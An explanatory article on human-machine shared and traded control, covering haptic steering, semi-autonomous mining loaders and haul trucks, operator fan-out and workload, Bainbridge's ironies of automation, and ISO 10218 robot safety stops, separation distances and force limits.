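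Averaging two safe steering commands can produce an unsafe one. An operator might steer 20 degrees left to pass a boulder in the middle of a wide road, while the control system steers 20 degrees right. With equal weights, the vehicle goes straight into the boulder. Giving the control system a weight of 0.7 turns the vehicle only 8 degrees right, which may not be enough.

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) makes this objection to blending in general, and adds that it can be very hard to predict when such a failure will happen. The failure occurs because the safe steering angles form two separate groups, and averaging an angle from each can give one that falls in the gap between them. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robot arms in cluttered spaces, but still counts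 blending among the most widely used methods.

An attentive operator would probably see the boulder getting closer and steer harder, and a weight that falls when the human and machine disagree would help. But both corrections take time. Blending seems safer for jobs such as lining up a drill, where every command between the human's and the machine's is also acceptable.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) attributes the failure to blending only the machine's single best decision with the operator's input. It proposes that the machine consider many possible paths for itself and the operator, then choose by safety, efficiency and how well the two agree. At the boulder, the control system would rate passing on the left nearly as good as passing on the right, so it would go left with the operator. This takes more computing and depends on a reasonable model of what the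 operator might do next.

### Sharing control through forces

Abbink and colleagues note that blending the inputs also hides the machine's activity from the operator unless the designer adds feedback. It leaves the machine with final authority over the result, which is a problem when the operator has good reason to overrule it.

Haptic (touch-based) shared control avoids this by having the person's hand and a motor push on the same lever or steering wheel, whose position becomes the command. The person can feel which way the motor is pushing and can give way or resist.

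Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms and the motor roughly as two springs attached to a steering wheel, each pulling toward its own preferred angle. If the wheel is at rest and forces from the road are left out, it settles at

angle = (K_human · angle_human + K_machine · angle_machine) / (K_human + K_machine)

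where each K is the stiffness of a spring. Suppose the driver aims for 20 degrees and the machine for 0. With equal stiffness, the wheel settles at 10 degrees. If the driver tenses up and becomes four times as stiff as the motor, it settles at 16.

This is still a weighted average, so a driver and a motor pulling in opposite directions could hold the wheel straight. But the driver feels the disagreement immediately and can change the weight by gripping harder. Izadi and Ghasemi's automation can also change its own stiffness. In their simulations, it softened to reduce disagreement when acting as an autopilot, and stiffened to avoid an obstacle when the driver's steering was not enough. The simulated drivers were equations, so real people might respond differently.

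The peg experiment used both methods, blending the two positions and also pushing on the operator's handle. The push was stiffer when the blend gave the machine more weight. With the handle 30 millimetres from the machine's path, the force ranged from 0.3 newtons to about 2.3 newtons, roughly the weight of four eggs. The operator could easily overcome even the stronger push.

Designers sometimes want a stronger force. A virtual fixture is a wall or guide rail that exists only in software, and the person feels it as resistance in the lever or tool. It can keep the tool out of a forbidden area or guide it along a path. It works much like a ruler, which helps someone draw a straight line quickly but leaves them to decide where the line should go.

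Abbink and colleagues give an example from bone surgery. The surgeon moves a robotic arm by hand to cut the bone and feels resistance only if the tool starts to leave the area in the surgical plan. An earlier surgical robot worked under supervisory control, cutting the bone by itself while the surgeon watched and could stop it.

Workers can also guide factory robots by hand. A sensor near the robot's gripper measures the strength and direction of the worker's push, and the motors move the arm that way. For example, a push of 20 newtons, about the force needed to hold up two kilograms, might move it at 0.2 metres per second. The robot carries its own weight and the load, so the worker can position a heavy car door with one hand. Motorised lifting aids do much the same with a hoist. A machine that only follows the worker's push adds strength but does not help steer. Adding a virtual fixture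 that guides the door toward its hinges would make this simultaneous control.

Sanfilippo, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *From caged robots to high-fives in robotics*, distinguish collaborating with a robot from just giving it commands by this exchange of forces through contact. When a person and a robot hold the same workpiece, each one's movement affects what the other can do next. Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine Symbiosis*, point out that models of shared control usually assume both have the same target position, and that incompatible targets lead to conflict. If a worker notices a scratch on the door and tries to put the door back on the rack while the robot is still fitting it, the two will pull against each other.

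### Helping the operators of large machines

An excavator operator has to coordinate several joints to move the bucket in a straight line. *A Haptically Enhanced Operational Concept for a Hydraulic Excavator* suggests that forces in the control levers could make levelling easier, keep the bucket inside a permitted area or guide it along a path. The operator could always overrule these forces, assuming the operator is stronger than the motor in the lever. Komatsu sells excavators that provide some of this help without forces in the levers. As the operator pulls the arm in, the control system raises or lowers the boom to keep the bucket from digging below the planned surface.

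Australia's dragline project was closer to traded control, since the operator filled the bucket and the machine then took over for the swing. Corke, Hainsworth and colleagues aimed to automate the dump and the return as well (*Automated control of a dragline using machine vision*, 1994). CSIRO's *Dragline Automation* compares the swing system to cruise control and describes trials on two draglines. The system was meant to make operation more consistent and put less strain on the boom. The second trial was promising but showed that the system needed up-to-date measurements of the terrain, which changes as the dragline digs and dumps.

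Some assistance systems only give advice. CSIRO's *Shovel Loading Automation* describes a display that shows a truck driver how to steer into position for loading and calculates a new path if the driver goes another way. The driver does all the driving, so this isn't simultaneous control.

Forestry has better data on how assistance affects operators, and its long hydraulic cranes are hard to coordinate in a similar way to excavators. Manner, Mörk and Englund describe boom-tip control, in which the operator directs the tip of the crane and a computer works out how to move each joint. Forest Machine Magazine's *Crane tip control makes it easier to manoeuvre the harvester crane* reports that boom-tip control made 18 beginners 9.5% faster on average in a test where they steered a crane to 13 standing trees.

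Skilled operators may gain less from automation than less skilled ones. Skogforsk's *Delautomatiserad skotarkran* (2017) used a simulator to test a crane that made some movements automatically. The automation tended to save time for people less skilled at manual operation, but it slowed down the most skilled.

Varga, Rothfuß and Hohmann (2022), in *Validation of a Limited Information Shared Controller*, simulated a vehicle with a large hydraulic arm, like those that mow roadside verges. Fourteen people used a joystick to collect as many blocks as they could with the arm while the vehicle drove along at a steady speed. Steering the vehicle also moves the base of the arm, so both affect where the tip goes. The results depended heavily on who steered:

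| Steering | Blocks collected (average) | Vehicle's average distance from its path |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | 98.5 | 46 cm |
| Automation that ignored the arm | 79.4 | 7 cm |
| Automation that responded to the operator's arm movements | 114.6 | 22 cm |

The automation that ignored the arm was by far the best at its own job, but people collected fewer blocks with it than when they did everything themselves. It kept the vehicle on its path even when a small detour would have brought a block within reach. The more cooperative version made such detours, although it had no information about which block the operator was after. Participants' scores were also much more alike with this version, perhaps partly because some were running out of blocks. The participants had practised for only about five minutes, so experienced operators might benefit less, as they did with the forestry crane.

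### Is it better than taking turns?

Abbink and colleagues propose three principles for simultaneous control, which they call axioms. The first is that the human and machine should each sense directly how the other is changing their command, without waiting to see what the equipment does. Haptic control meets this condition, but blending without feedback doesn't. To reduce conflict, they also recommend modelling the machine's actions on human behaviour, and giving the person enough time and ability to influence the machine when the two disagree.

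According to the second axiom, sharing control is most useful for safety where conditions can change quickly beyond what the designers planned for and the person must adapt at once. It is most useful for performance where the person's own perception, thinking or control is the main limit and the machine can make up for it. The third axiom is that researchers should test these systems outside the conditions they were designed for as well as inside them.

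The axioms are closer to design advice than to established findings. Abbink and colleagues write that many researchers, themselves included, believe simultaneous control could reduce the known problems of traded control, such as lost skills and poor situation awareness, but that "solid evidence" is lacking. Most experiments had compared simultaneous control with manual control, on tasks that suited the machine. Abbink and colleagues also accept that traded control may be better when there is plenty of time for a handover, because the person can safely attend to something else in the meantime.

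They found one direct comparison, made on busy expressways around Minneapolis. Drivers liked a gas pedal that pushed back against the foot better than adaptive cruise control, mainly because the cruise control kept shutting off in slow traffic and they were tired of turning it back on. A cruise control that worked at low speeds might have done just as well.

Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful comparison in *Sharing but Not Caring*. In virtual reality, 20 people guided a robot along a forest path, with a one-second delay on their controls. In one condition, they could press a button and steer the robot themselves. In the other, the robot always steered, but they could shift its planned path left or right. The robot couldn't detect pools of toxic waste on the way, so people had to step in, which fits the advice to test a machine beyond its limits. In a second experiment,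 20 other people also had to spot animals.

Neither experiment found a significant difference between sharing and switching. In the first, the average workload score was 48.5 with sharing and 50.9 with switching, and the trips took 283 seconds with sharing and 287 with switching. Eleven of the 20 participants preferred switching, while preferences in the second experiment split evenly. Experiments this small can easily miss a difference, but for most measures the statistical analysis gave moderate to strong evidence that there was none.

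This counts against the idea that sharing control is better in general. It is weaker evidence about haptic control, because the participants felt no forces from the robot and influenced its route but not its moment-to-moment steering. An earlier version of the same robot returned to its own path as soon as people stopped correcting it, and they complained of "fighting against the robot".

Even if haptic control did beat switching, that might be because operators had more information. In *Enhancing excavation performance and situational awareness* (2025), 62 people controlled a virtual excavator remotely. Feedback through small electrical pulses on the skin reduced their workload and improved their control, although the machine wasn't sharing any of the digging. New Atlas reports that an arm-like excavator controller from MIT let novices match experts from their first session, without any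 force feedback. An experiment that compares a haptic lever with an ordinary joystick can't show whether a benefit comes from sharing control or from having a better lever.

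## Taking turns, and supervising several machines at once

Simultaneous control occupies a person for as long as the machine is working. Most semi-autonomous machines in mines use traded control, which leaves the person free between turns for other work, often running another machine. The number of machines one person can look after depends on when the handovers happen in the working cycle and how long each turn lasts.

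### The loader's two handovers

Underground metal mines collect broken rock with load-haul-dump machines (LHDs), long, low loaders that fill their buckets, carry the rock along a tunnel and tip it out. Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in central New South Wales, has a well-documented fleet of them. The mine uses block caving, in which miners undercut the ore so that it breaks up and falls into openings called drawpoints, where the loaders collect it. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) describes how operators work with the automated system that the mine began installing in 2010. It is partly an insider's account, because one of its four authors managed the automation project.

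The operator sits in a control room on the surface, with joysticks and pedals like those in a loader's cab. One screen shows video from the loader beside a diagram of its position between the tunnel walls. The operator fills the bucket by teleoperation, then makes the first handover by switching the loader to autonomous mode. The loader drives to a bin, tips out the ore and returns to the next drawpoint the operator has chosen. The second handover happens there, when the operator takes control again to fill the bucket.

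The operator can also influence the part of the trip that the loader drives by itself. If a stretch of road has deteriorated, the operator marks it on a map and sets a lower speed limit there. If a loader breaks down, the operator usually changes the planned order of drawpoints.

*The Road to the Mine of the Future* (Ruiz-del-Solar, 2025) calls this division of work the current standard for semi-autonomous loaders. The paper lists 59 kinds of work in a typical block-caving mine. Only six are autonomous anywhere in the world, eight are teleoperated, and 45 are manual. A semi-autonomous loader falls into two of these groups because it hauls and dumps autonomously but is teleoperated while loading.

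That may change. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) report in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* that major manufacturers already offered automatic bucket filling, which would remove both routine handovers. Their NIOSH-funded study drew on visits to ten mines in four countries.

Northparkes got 23% more ore a day with the semi-autonomous loaders. These loaders were only slightly more productive per hour than loaders with drivers, according to Mining Monthly's *Underground automation leader reaps benefits*, and most of the gain came from running them for more of the day. Unlike a driver in a cab, an operator on the surface can keep a loader working through blasting and shift changes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found more generally that teleoperated buckets carried less rock on average than buckets filled from the cab, but that longer working hours more than made up for the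 smaller loads.

### Dozers, longwalls and haul trucks

At some surface coal mines, semi-autonomous dozers push away the rock that covers the coal, each working back and forth in its own strip, or slot. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the operator assigns a dozer to a slot and makes the first push by teleoperation. The dozer then works alone until it finishes the job or has made 12 passes, when the operator has to reconnect to it. This limit ensures that someone regularly returns to a machine that could otherwise run unattended for a long time.

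One person can supervise up to four of these dozers. In the system Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe, the main screen shows all four camera views from the selected dozer, while a small side panel shows two views from each of the others. An operator concentrating on one dozer can therefore easily miss trouble at another. This happened at the Wilpinjong mine in 2019, when a dozer reversed into an excavator while the operator was looking for a fault on a different dozer.

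At one underground mine, the driller sat in a drill's cab, entered the pattern, depths and angles of the holes, and set the machine drilling. The driller was then free to do the same at another drill. Elsewhere the operator works from a control room. One remote drill workstation uses a wireless Xbox controller whose buttons do different things in drilling, setup and driving modes, so an operator who mistakes the mode can cause an unintended movement. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest using sound to indicate the mode, since the operator's eyes are already busy.

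On an automated longwall, handovers don't happen at fixed points in the cycle. The guidance system steers continuously and plots the position of the face in three dimensions, while operators watch from the surface and make corrections when needed. At the mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, this arrangement had moved two miners to the surface. Most of the crew still worked underground, though in less dangerous places. CSIRO attributes a productivity gain of 5 to 10% to longwall automation, mainly because the machine cuts more consistently.

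Driverless haul trucks need even less routine attention, because they can go from one load to the next without a command from the control room. But a worker called a builder has to use the control system to draw the virtual roads they follow, and change them as the mine changes. A controller plans the trucks' work and deals with problems.

These people also have to supply information that a driver would pick up from the cab. The trucks can't see that a road is wet, so someone has to notice the rain and the control room has to add a lower speed limit to the map. A driver would slow down, and might warn the other drivers by radio. If a truck loses its connection or can't continue by itself, a worker may have to go out to it and drive it manually.

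### How many machines one person can run

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can control at once "fan-out". Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it for identical machines that work independently:

fan-out = 1 + (time a machine can run alone) / (time it needs attention)

Suppose an operator takes 1 minute to fill a loader's bucket, and the loader then takes 3 minutes to drive to the bin, tip out the ore and return. During those 3 minutes the operator can fill the buckets of three other loaders, and the first one gets back just as the operator finishes. The formula gives 1 + 3/1 = 4 loaders. With a fifth, at least one loader would always be waiting at a drawpoint.

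Crandall and colleagues treat this number as an upper limit. In the example, an operator with four loaders spends the whole shift filling buckets, with no time to look at a map, answer the radio or rest. With three loaders, the operator gets one free minute in every four.

Crews at Northparkes reached a similar conclusion by trying it: one person could run four loaders, but they found this too tiring and decided that three was best. At the George Fisher mine in Queensland, the system also lets each operator control up to three machines, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant automates machinery to operate northwest Qld mine ‘around the clock’*. These figures agree with the example partly by luck, because its times of 3 minutes and 1 minute are invented, and real times vary with the length of the tunnel and the state of the rock pile.

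Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide the attention time into four parts: checking all the machines to see which one needs help, remembering what that machine was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two should take longer as the number of machines grows. If going from three loaders to four raised the attention time in the example from 60 seconds to 75, the limit would fall to 1 + 3/1.25 = 3.4 loaders, and the operator could no longer keep up with the fourth.

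The time a machine can run alone is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long each robot ran before it arrived or got stuck. People in the experiments left the robots alone for much less time. They could often see a dead end coming and redirected the robot early, or set short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Better automation may therefore not free much of an operator's time until the operator trusts it.

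Olsen and Wood switched to measuring activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching. They calculate fan-out by dividing activity time by attention time. A car stops making progress almost as soon as someone stops steering it, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive one car. A factory robot might take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person could keep a great many going.

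How long a machine can run alone also depends on the standard it has to meet. Crandall and colleagues measure it as the time until the machine's performance falls below a chosen threshold. A loader waiting at a drawpoint reduces the mine's production but does no harm, so a mine that accepts some waiting can give each operator more loaders.

A mixed group passes their test if each machine can run alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose a drill that needs 2 minutes of attention replaces one of the four loaders. A loader may now wait 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 minutes for its turn, but it can run alone for only 3, so the group fails.

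One person can supervise many more machines in a truck fleet. A haulage controller interviewed by the researcher Pascoe, and quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, said that one controller, working with one builder, looked after 25 trucks on average. The formula would give this number if each truck could run alone for 24 minutes after every minute of attention, which seems plausible for a truck that needs no help with its ordinary cycle. But comparing 25 trucks with three loaders exaggerates the difference, because the trucks occupied two people in the control room and needed others in the pit to report on the roads and rescue stopped trucks.

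The formula also fits trucks less well because it applies only if no machine's performance depends on another's. Trucks share roads, so one breakdown can hold up several, and heavy rain can affect the whole fleet at once. Even if each truck needs only a minute of attention every 25 minutes, five may need it in the same minute. Pascoe and colleagues noted that supervisors could face network outages, sliding trucks and broken-down machines while doing their ordinary monitoring.

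The controller in Pascoe's interviews said that 40 truck drivers could each think for themselves, but now one person had to plan the work for the whole group, and it was "constant just churn". An experienced Australian trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that burn-out was common among controllers. Another researcher, Chirgwin, visited several control rooms and often saw controllers stay beyond their 12-hour shifts. Some went up to six hours without even a toilet break, because there was often nobody to replace them.

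Much of this workload comes from reports and calls rather than from the trucks themselves. All the controllers Chirgwin interviewed had to write reports on their shifts, although the system already recorded a lot of data. Routine requests for access to the site interrupted builders during work that needed long concentration. People in the pit couldn't tell whether a controller was already busy with another call. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one operator receive a second radio call while still entering the first caller's request into the software. The operator then had to ask the second caller to repeat the message. Giving each controller fewer trucks would reduce the workload, and so would removing the reports and having someone else answer the calls.

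Mines have struggled to recruit enough controllers. The shortage means more work for existing controllers, some of whom burn out and leave, and makes it harder to release people for training.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A person who supervises machines may have too little to do as well as too much. The best-known account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It mainly concerns industrial plants that process materials continuously, where operators watched an automatic process and took over if it went wrong.

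Designers who think operators are unreliable may try to get rid of them, and Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. First, the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Second, the designers still leave operators the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. These tasks may be largely unrelated, and designers may give little thought to helping people perform them.

Another irony is that operators lose practice while they watch the machine, but need more skill than usual when they have to take over, because something has probably already gone wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner again.

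The operator also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

Simply watching is difficult too. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on something for only about half an hour if it rarely changes. A company can use an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, a person who has to check those decisions as they happen has what Bainbridge called "an impossible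 task".

These points apply to some mining jobs much better than others. A loader operator who fills a bucket every minute or two does not sit idle for half an hour, and constantly practises the hardest part of the work. A truck controller is more likely to have too much happening than too little. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their ordinary work. Her argument is strongest for equipment that runs well for long periods and then suddenly needs a skilled person.

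Loaders and trucks also have an advantage over aircraft because they can usually just stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, because then nobody has to take over in a hurry. But the control system has to detect the problem first. She warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and that by the time it no longer can, the operator may have little chance of correcting the fault.

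### Evidence from experiments

Bainbridge described a loss of readiness that researchers call the "out-of-the-loop" problem. People who watch an automated system tend to take longer to decide what to do when it fails, especially if they have lost track of the situation. They may also stop watching. Janssen and colleagues cite a review of driving-assistance research which found that drivers with more automation were more likely to do other things, which made them less aware of the road and worse at responding to alerts.

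The broadest test is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation generally went with better performance while everything was working, but with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when people had to return to manual control. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree has farther to fall. The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear once the automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began to choose actions for them.

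The individual experiments disagreed a good deal, and several found no loss at all on the return to manual control. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, also doubted that the results applied to complicated jobs. They tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear plant and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that this experiment hadn't properly tested it. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

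This dispute makes it risky to predict how much worse a mine's operators would perform after a failure. Their work is complicated, like a nuclear operator's, but they may not have the same expertise if their control room can't spare people for training.

### Losing skills and losing cues

Reports from mines support Bainbridge's point about skills, though they rely mostly on interviews, not measurements. Haight and Burgess-Limerick were told that automatic drilling had led to a loss of manual drilling skill at an underground mine. The drills couldn't cope with all ground conditions, so people still had to take over in the most difficult ones. The researcher Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for machines that do the easy work and leave people the hard work. At one metal mine, the drill could drill the whole pattern by itself, but an operator stayed underground with it in case the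 ground caused trouble.

Knowledge of the mine can disappear as well. In one control room that ran automatic trains, staff spoke of doing "a number 22", which meant trying to fill a 22nd wagon on a train that had only 21. Inexperienced operators were more likely to make such mistakes. Staff thought that newcomers needed to understand the underground equipment, that this was hard to learn from the surface, and that there could be trouble when the current operators retired. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983 about plants that relied on former manual operators.

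Operators in a control room also lose much of what they would hear and feel beside the machine. A driller beside the rig can hear the drill enter a cavity or a patch of clay. On the longwall, operators missed the sound and vibration of the equipment, and could see only where there were cameras. Loader operators can't feel a rough road, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick were told that operators might let a loader drive fast enough to increase its maintenance needs. At Northparkes, however, the semi-autonomous loaders suffered less wear, which helped cut their operating costs by 23%, according to Mining Monthly.

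Operators don't always want the missing sensations sent to the control room. The Northparkes loaders have microphones, but the operators leave the sound off because they find it more annoying than useful. In trials of remotely operated dozers, picture quality mattered most, and adding a sense of motion brought no further improvement in performance.

A camera feed sometimes preserves a useful cue by accident. Northparkes operators find it hard to judge when a lowered bucket has reached the ground, and pushing it down too hard lifts the front wheels and makes them slip. One operator watched for the camera to shake as the bucket touched down. An engineer who steadied the picture might have removed this cue without knowing that anyone used it.

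Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. The Northparkes system originally showed operators many fault alarms that were useful to engineers setting up the loaders but irrelevant to everyday work. Operators had to acknowledge each one, and they got so used to unimportant messages that at least once an operator failed to react to a critical error. The mine then reduced the number of alarms.

A more recent case suggests that the right balance is still hard to find. *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity* (2026) reports interviews with ten people, five of them control-room operators, at an underground mine that began automating its loaders in 2022. The system had no audible alarms, and operators relied on it to highlight every abnormal situation. One operator found the work about as demanding as driving, while another found it harder because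 it was difficult to concentrate after long periods of monitoring. Some ran only one loader and others up to three, so a system may allow more loaders than many operators can comfortably handle.

### Changing the job to suit the operator

At the automated longwall, miners work some shifts in the control room and others at the face. This maintains their skills and their knowledge of conditions underground, and no one has to spend every shift in front of screens. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. But rotation depends on having jobs at the face, so further automation will reduce the opportunities for it.

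Northparkes relied more on letting operators change the system. Before the mine introduced it, representatives of everyone affected spent three days working out how it would change each job. Operators then kept a list of problems and requests, and the manufacturer had staff on site who could respond quickly.

Several changes replaced cues that operators had lost. Loaders were hitting the tunnel walls during teleoperation, so someone suggested using the laser scanners that already guided automatic driving. The operator's diagram now changes colour when the loader gets close to a wall, and the loader brakes before it hits. Operators also couldn't tell when the wheels were spinning and getting damaged, so engineers added a sensor and made the wheels on the diagram change colour. Dust on the cameras and scanners kept stopping the automation, and crews found a way to dump water on the devices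 while designers were still considering other solutions.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues credit this involvement with much of the project's success. Its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed, and the 23% rise in daily output is a result for the whole system. The comparison with other mines is also uneven. Northparkes succeeded only on its third attempt, and at least one other mine gave up because of a problem that no interface could fix. That mine's tunnels branched off a tight spiral. Drivers would force a loader round a bend even if it scraped the wall, but an automated loader stopped when it got too close.

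The crews at Northparkes also decided how to share the loaders. Some crews assigned three loaders to each operator, while others let any of the three operators on shift take any loader. Having a fixed set of loaders should make it easier to remember what each machine is doing, whereas sharing them all lets an operator with a free minute help a colleague who has fallen behind. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues thought comparing the crews could show which methods worked better, but they did not identify a better one.

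A flexible system can also change how much the machine does according to how busy the operator is. *Human Factor Issues with Automated Mining Equipment* (2011) says this is expected to keep operators more aware, because the demands of the task better match the attention they have available. But switching automation on and off also takes effort, often at the busiest moments, and each switch is another chance for the operator to mistake which mode the machine is in.

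Some mines try to restore contact between the control room and the people underground. Operators in the 2026 interviews felt isolated, partly because the underground crew worked a different shift. Handovers between shifts were also short. One mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited kept its loader control room underground, which staff thought was better for communication. Most others preferred to have the control room on the surface, or even in a distant city, to reduce travel and attract people who don't want to live near a mine. Canadian Mining Journal reports that a silver and lead mine in Queensland runs its loaders from centres both on the surface and underground.

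Training is likely to become more important as fewer operators have driven the machines they supervise. A Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees and moved 80 of them to its automated haulage system. They trained extensively on simulators, particularly in spotting trouble early enough to stop a truck, and earned certificates based on their simulator hours. The Kiirunavaara mine in Sweden has both manual and semi-autonomous loaders, so its drivers can learn to operate either kind. At a mine with only semi-autonomous loaders, operators still get practice from filling each bucket by hand. Automatic bucket filling would remove that practice, and operators might then fill a bucket by hand only when the rock was too awkward for the machine.

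## Protective stops, exclusion zones and who can override whom

The Northparkes loaders brake near a tunnel wall even if the operator is still pushing the joystick forward. When a loader is driving itself, the operator can stop it from the control room. The operator and the machine can each override the other, mostly by slowing or stopping the loader. This matters most when only one of them has detected a hazard, such as a colleague whom the sensors have missed or a wall that the camera doesn't show.

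### Stops that people command

The emergency stop, usually a red button, overrides every other command in every mode. Once pressed, the button stays down until someone releases it. Restarting the machine then takes a separate command, which should come only after someone has checked that nobody is in the way.

A robot arm that loses power at full speed relies on its brakes alone and may swing off its path, so cutting the power immediately isn't always the best way to stop it. The control system can instead slow the arm with its motors, then either cut the power or leave it on. An emergency stop must end with the power off, but an automatic protective stop can leave it on so that work resumes quickly, if a separate safety function checks that the arm stays still.

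People who program or repair a robot often have to stand within its reach, where a stop button on the wall is little use, so they carry a control box with a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if they let go or squeeze harder, because a frightened person may do either. In manual mode the robot normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, which gives the person time to step away.

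*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition allows faster movement in manual mode only for checking a program and only with an enabling switch. It also sets rules for when control at the robot takes priority over control through a network, so that someone in an office can't start a robot while a colleague is working on it. Wireless control boxes must identify the robot they are paired with and detect a lost signal. Otherwise a worker might stop the wrong robot, or press the button and get no response.

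Mine control rooms can usually stop either a single autonomous truck or all of them, and some mines give people in the pit a portable radio button that stops every autonomous truck in range. Stopping them all is expensive, but a person who sees something going wrong may not know which truck is involved and shouldn't have to find out first.

### Fences and interlocks

The gate in a robot's fence has an interlock, a switch that triggers a protective stop when the gate opens. If the robot takes a long time to stop, a lock can also keep the gate shut until the robot has stopped. Where workers have to pass parts in and out, a curtain of light beams can replace the gate, and anything that breaks a beam stops the robot.

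Closing the gate must not restart the robot, since someone may still be inside. The worker has to press a reset button, which should be outside the fence at a place with a clear view of the whole cell. The 2025 edition lists this restart interlock as a separate safety function.

Software now provides many of these protections and can limit where an arm goes without a physical barrier, so a wrong setting can be as dangerous as a missing fence. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition requires an assessment of how an intruder might get into the control system, as well as checksums, which are short codes that show whether someone has changed the safety settings.

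The standard also specifies how reliable the safety functions must be. On most robots they must meet "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure, on average, per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. Small, slow robots need only level b, less than one per 100,000 hours. To qualify, the arm must weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

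### Keeping a distance from the robot

The two main ways to protect a worker without a fence are separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot before anyone can touch it, and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it from hurting too much.

*ISO/TS 15066*, a technical specification from 2016, set out both methods in detail. ISO (2025) then moved most of this supplementary specification into the main standard, in the second edition of ISO 10218's part on installing robots. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead, because a robot that is safe with one tool or task may be dangerous with another.

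For separation monitoring, the control system has to know how close a person can get before the robot must start to stop:

protective distance = human travel + robot travel during reaction + robot stopping distance + margins

A person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. Suppose a worker walks toward a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual design figure, while the robot moves toward the worker at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In those 0.4 seconds the worker covers 0.64 metres, and the robot moves 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. A margin of 0.20 metres for measurement errors and for an arm reaching ahead of the body brings the required separation to 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

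People can safely come closer to a slower robot. If the same robot had already slowed to 0.25 metres per second and could brake just as hard, the distance would fall to about 0.51 metres. This is why many cells slow the robot before they stop it. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field and stops when they reach the edge of the protective field. A camera can also record where people tend to stand in the cell, and software then suggests better boundaries.

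Reversing the calculation gives the highest speed allowed at a given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, assume a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. With a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, their formula allows the robot about 1.4 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres and 0.56 at 1 metre, and requires it to be stationary at 0.49 metres.

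The formula assumes that the person keeps walking straight at the robot, so the robot slows down even when a worker turns away or stops to pick something up. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot near a moving person for more than four hours. The robot completed 41 laps of its task with the standard method and 994 with a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach. This controller could also swerve around the person, unlike the standard method, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better prediction. Parma and colleagues warn that swerving can make a robot hit fixed equipment or confuse the worker. Another version of their controller kept the robot much closer to the planned path.

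### Limiting the force of contact

Force limiting suits jobs in which the worker and robot need to be within arm's reach of each other. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot bumps into a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it traps the body part against something, such as a table. Each type has its own force and pressure limits, which the 2025 edition gives for 29 places on the body.

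In the 2016 specification, the quasi-static limit for the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and the transient limit is twice that. The pressure limits come from an experiment in which 100 adults reported when pressure on their skin began to hurt. Because these limits are based on pain, they should leave some margin before injury.

The specification also shows how to turn a force limit into a speed limit, by treating the body part as a mass attached to a spring:

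maximum speed = force limit / √(combined mass × stiffness)

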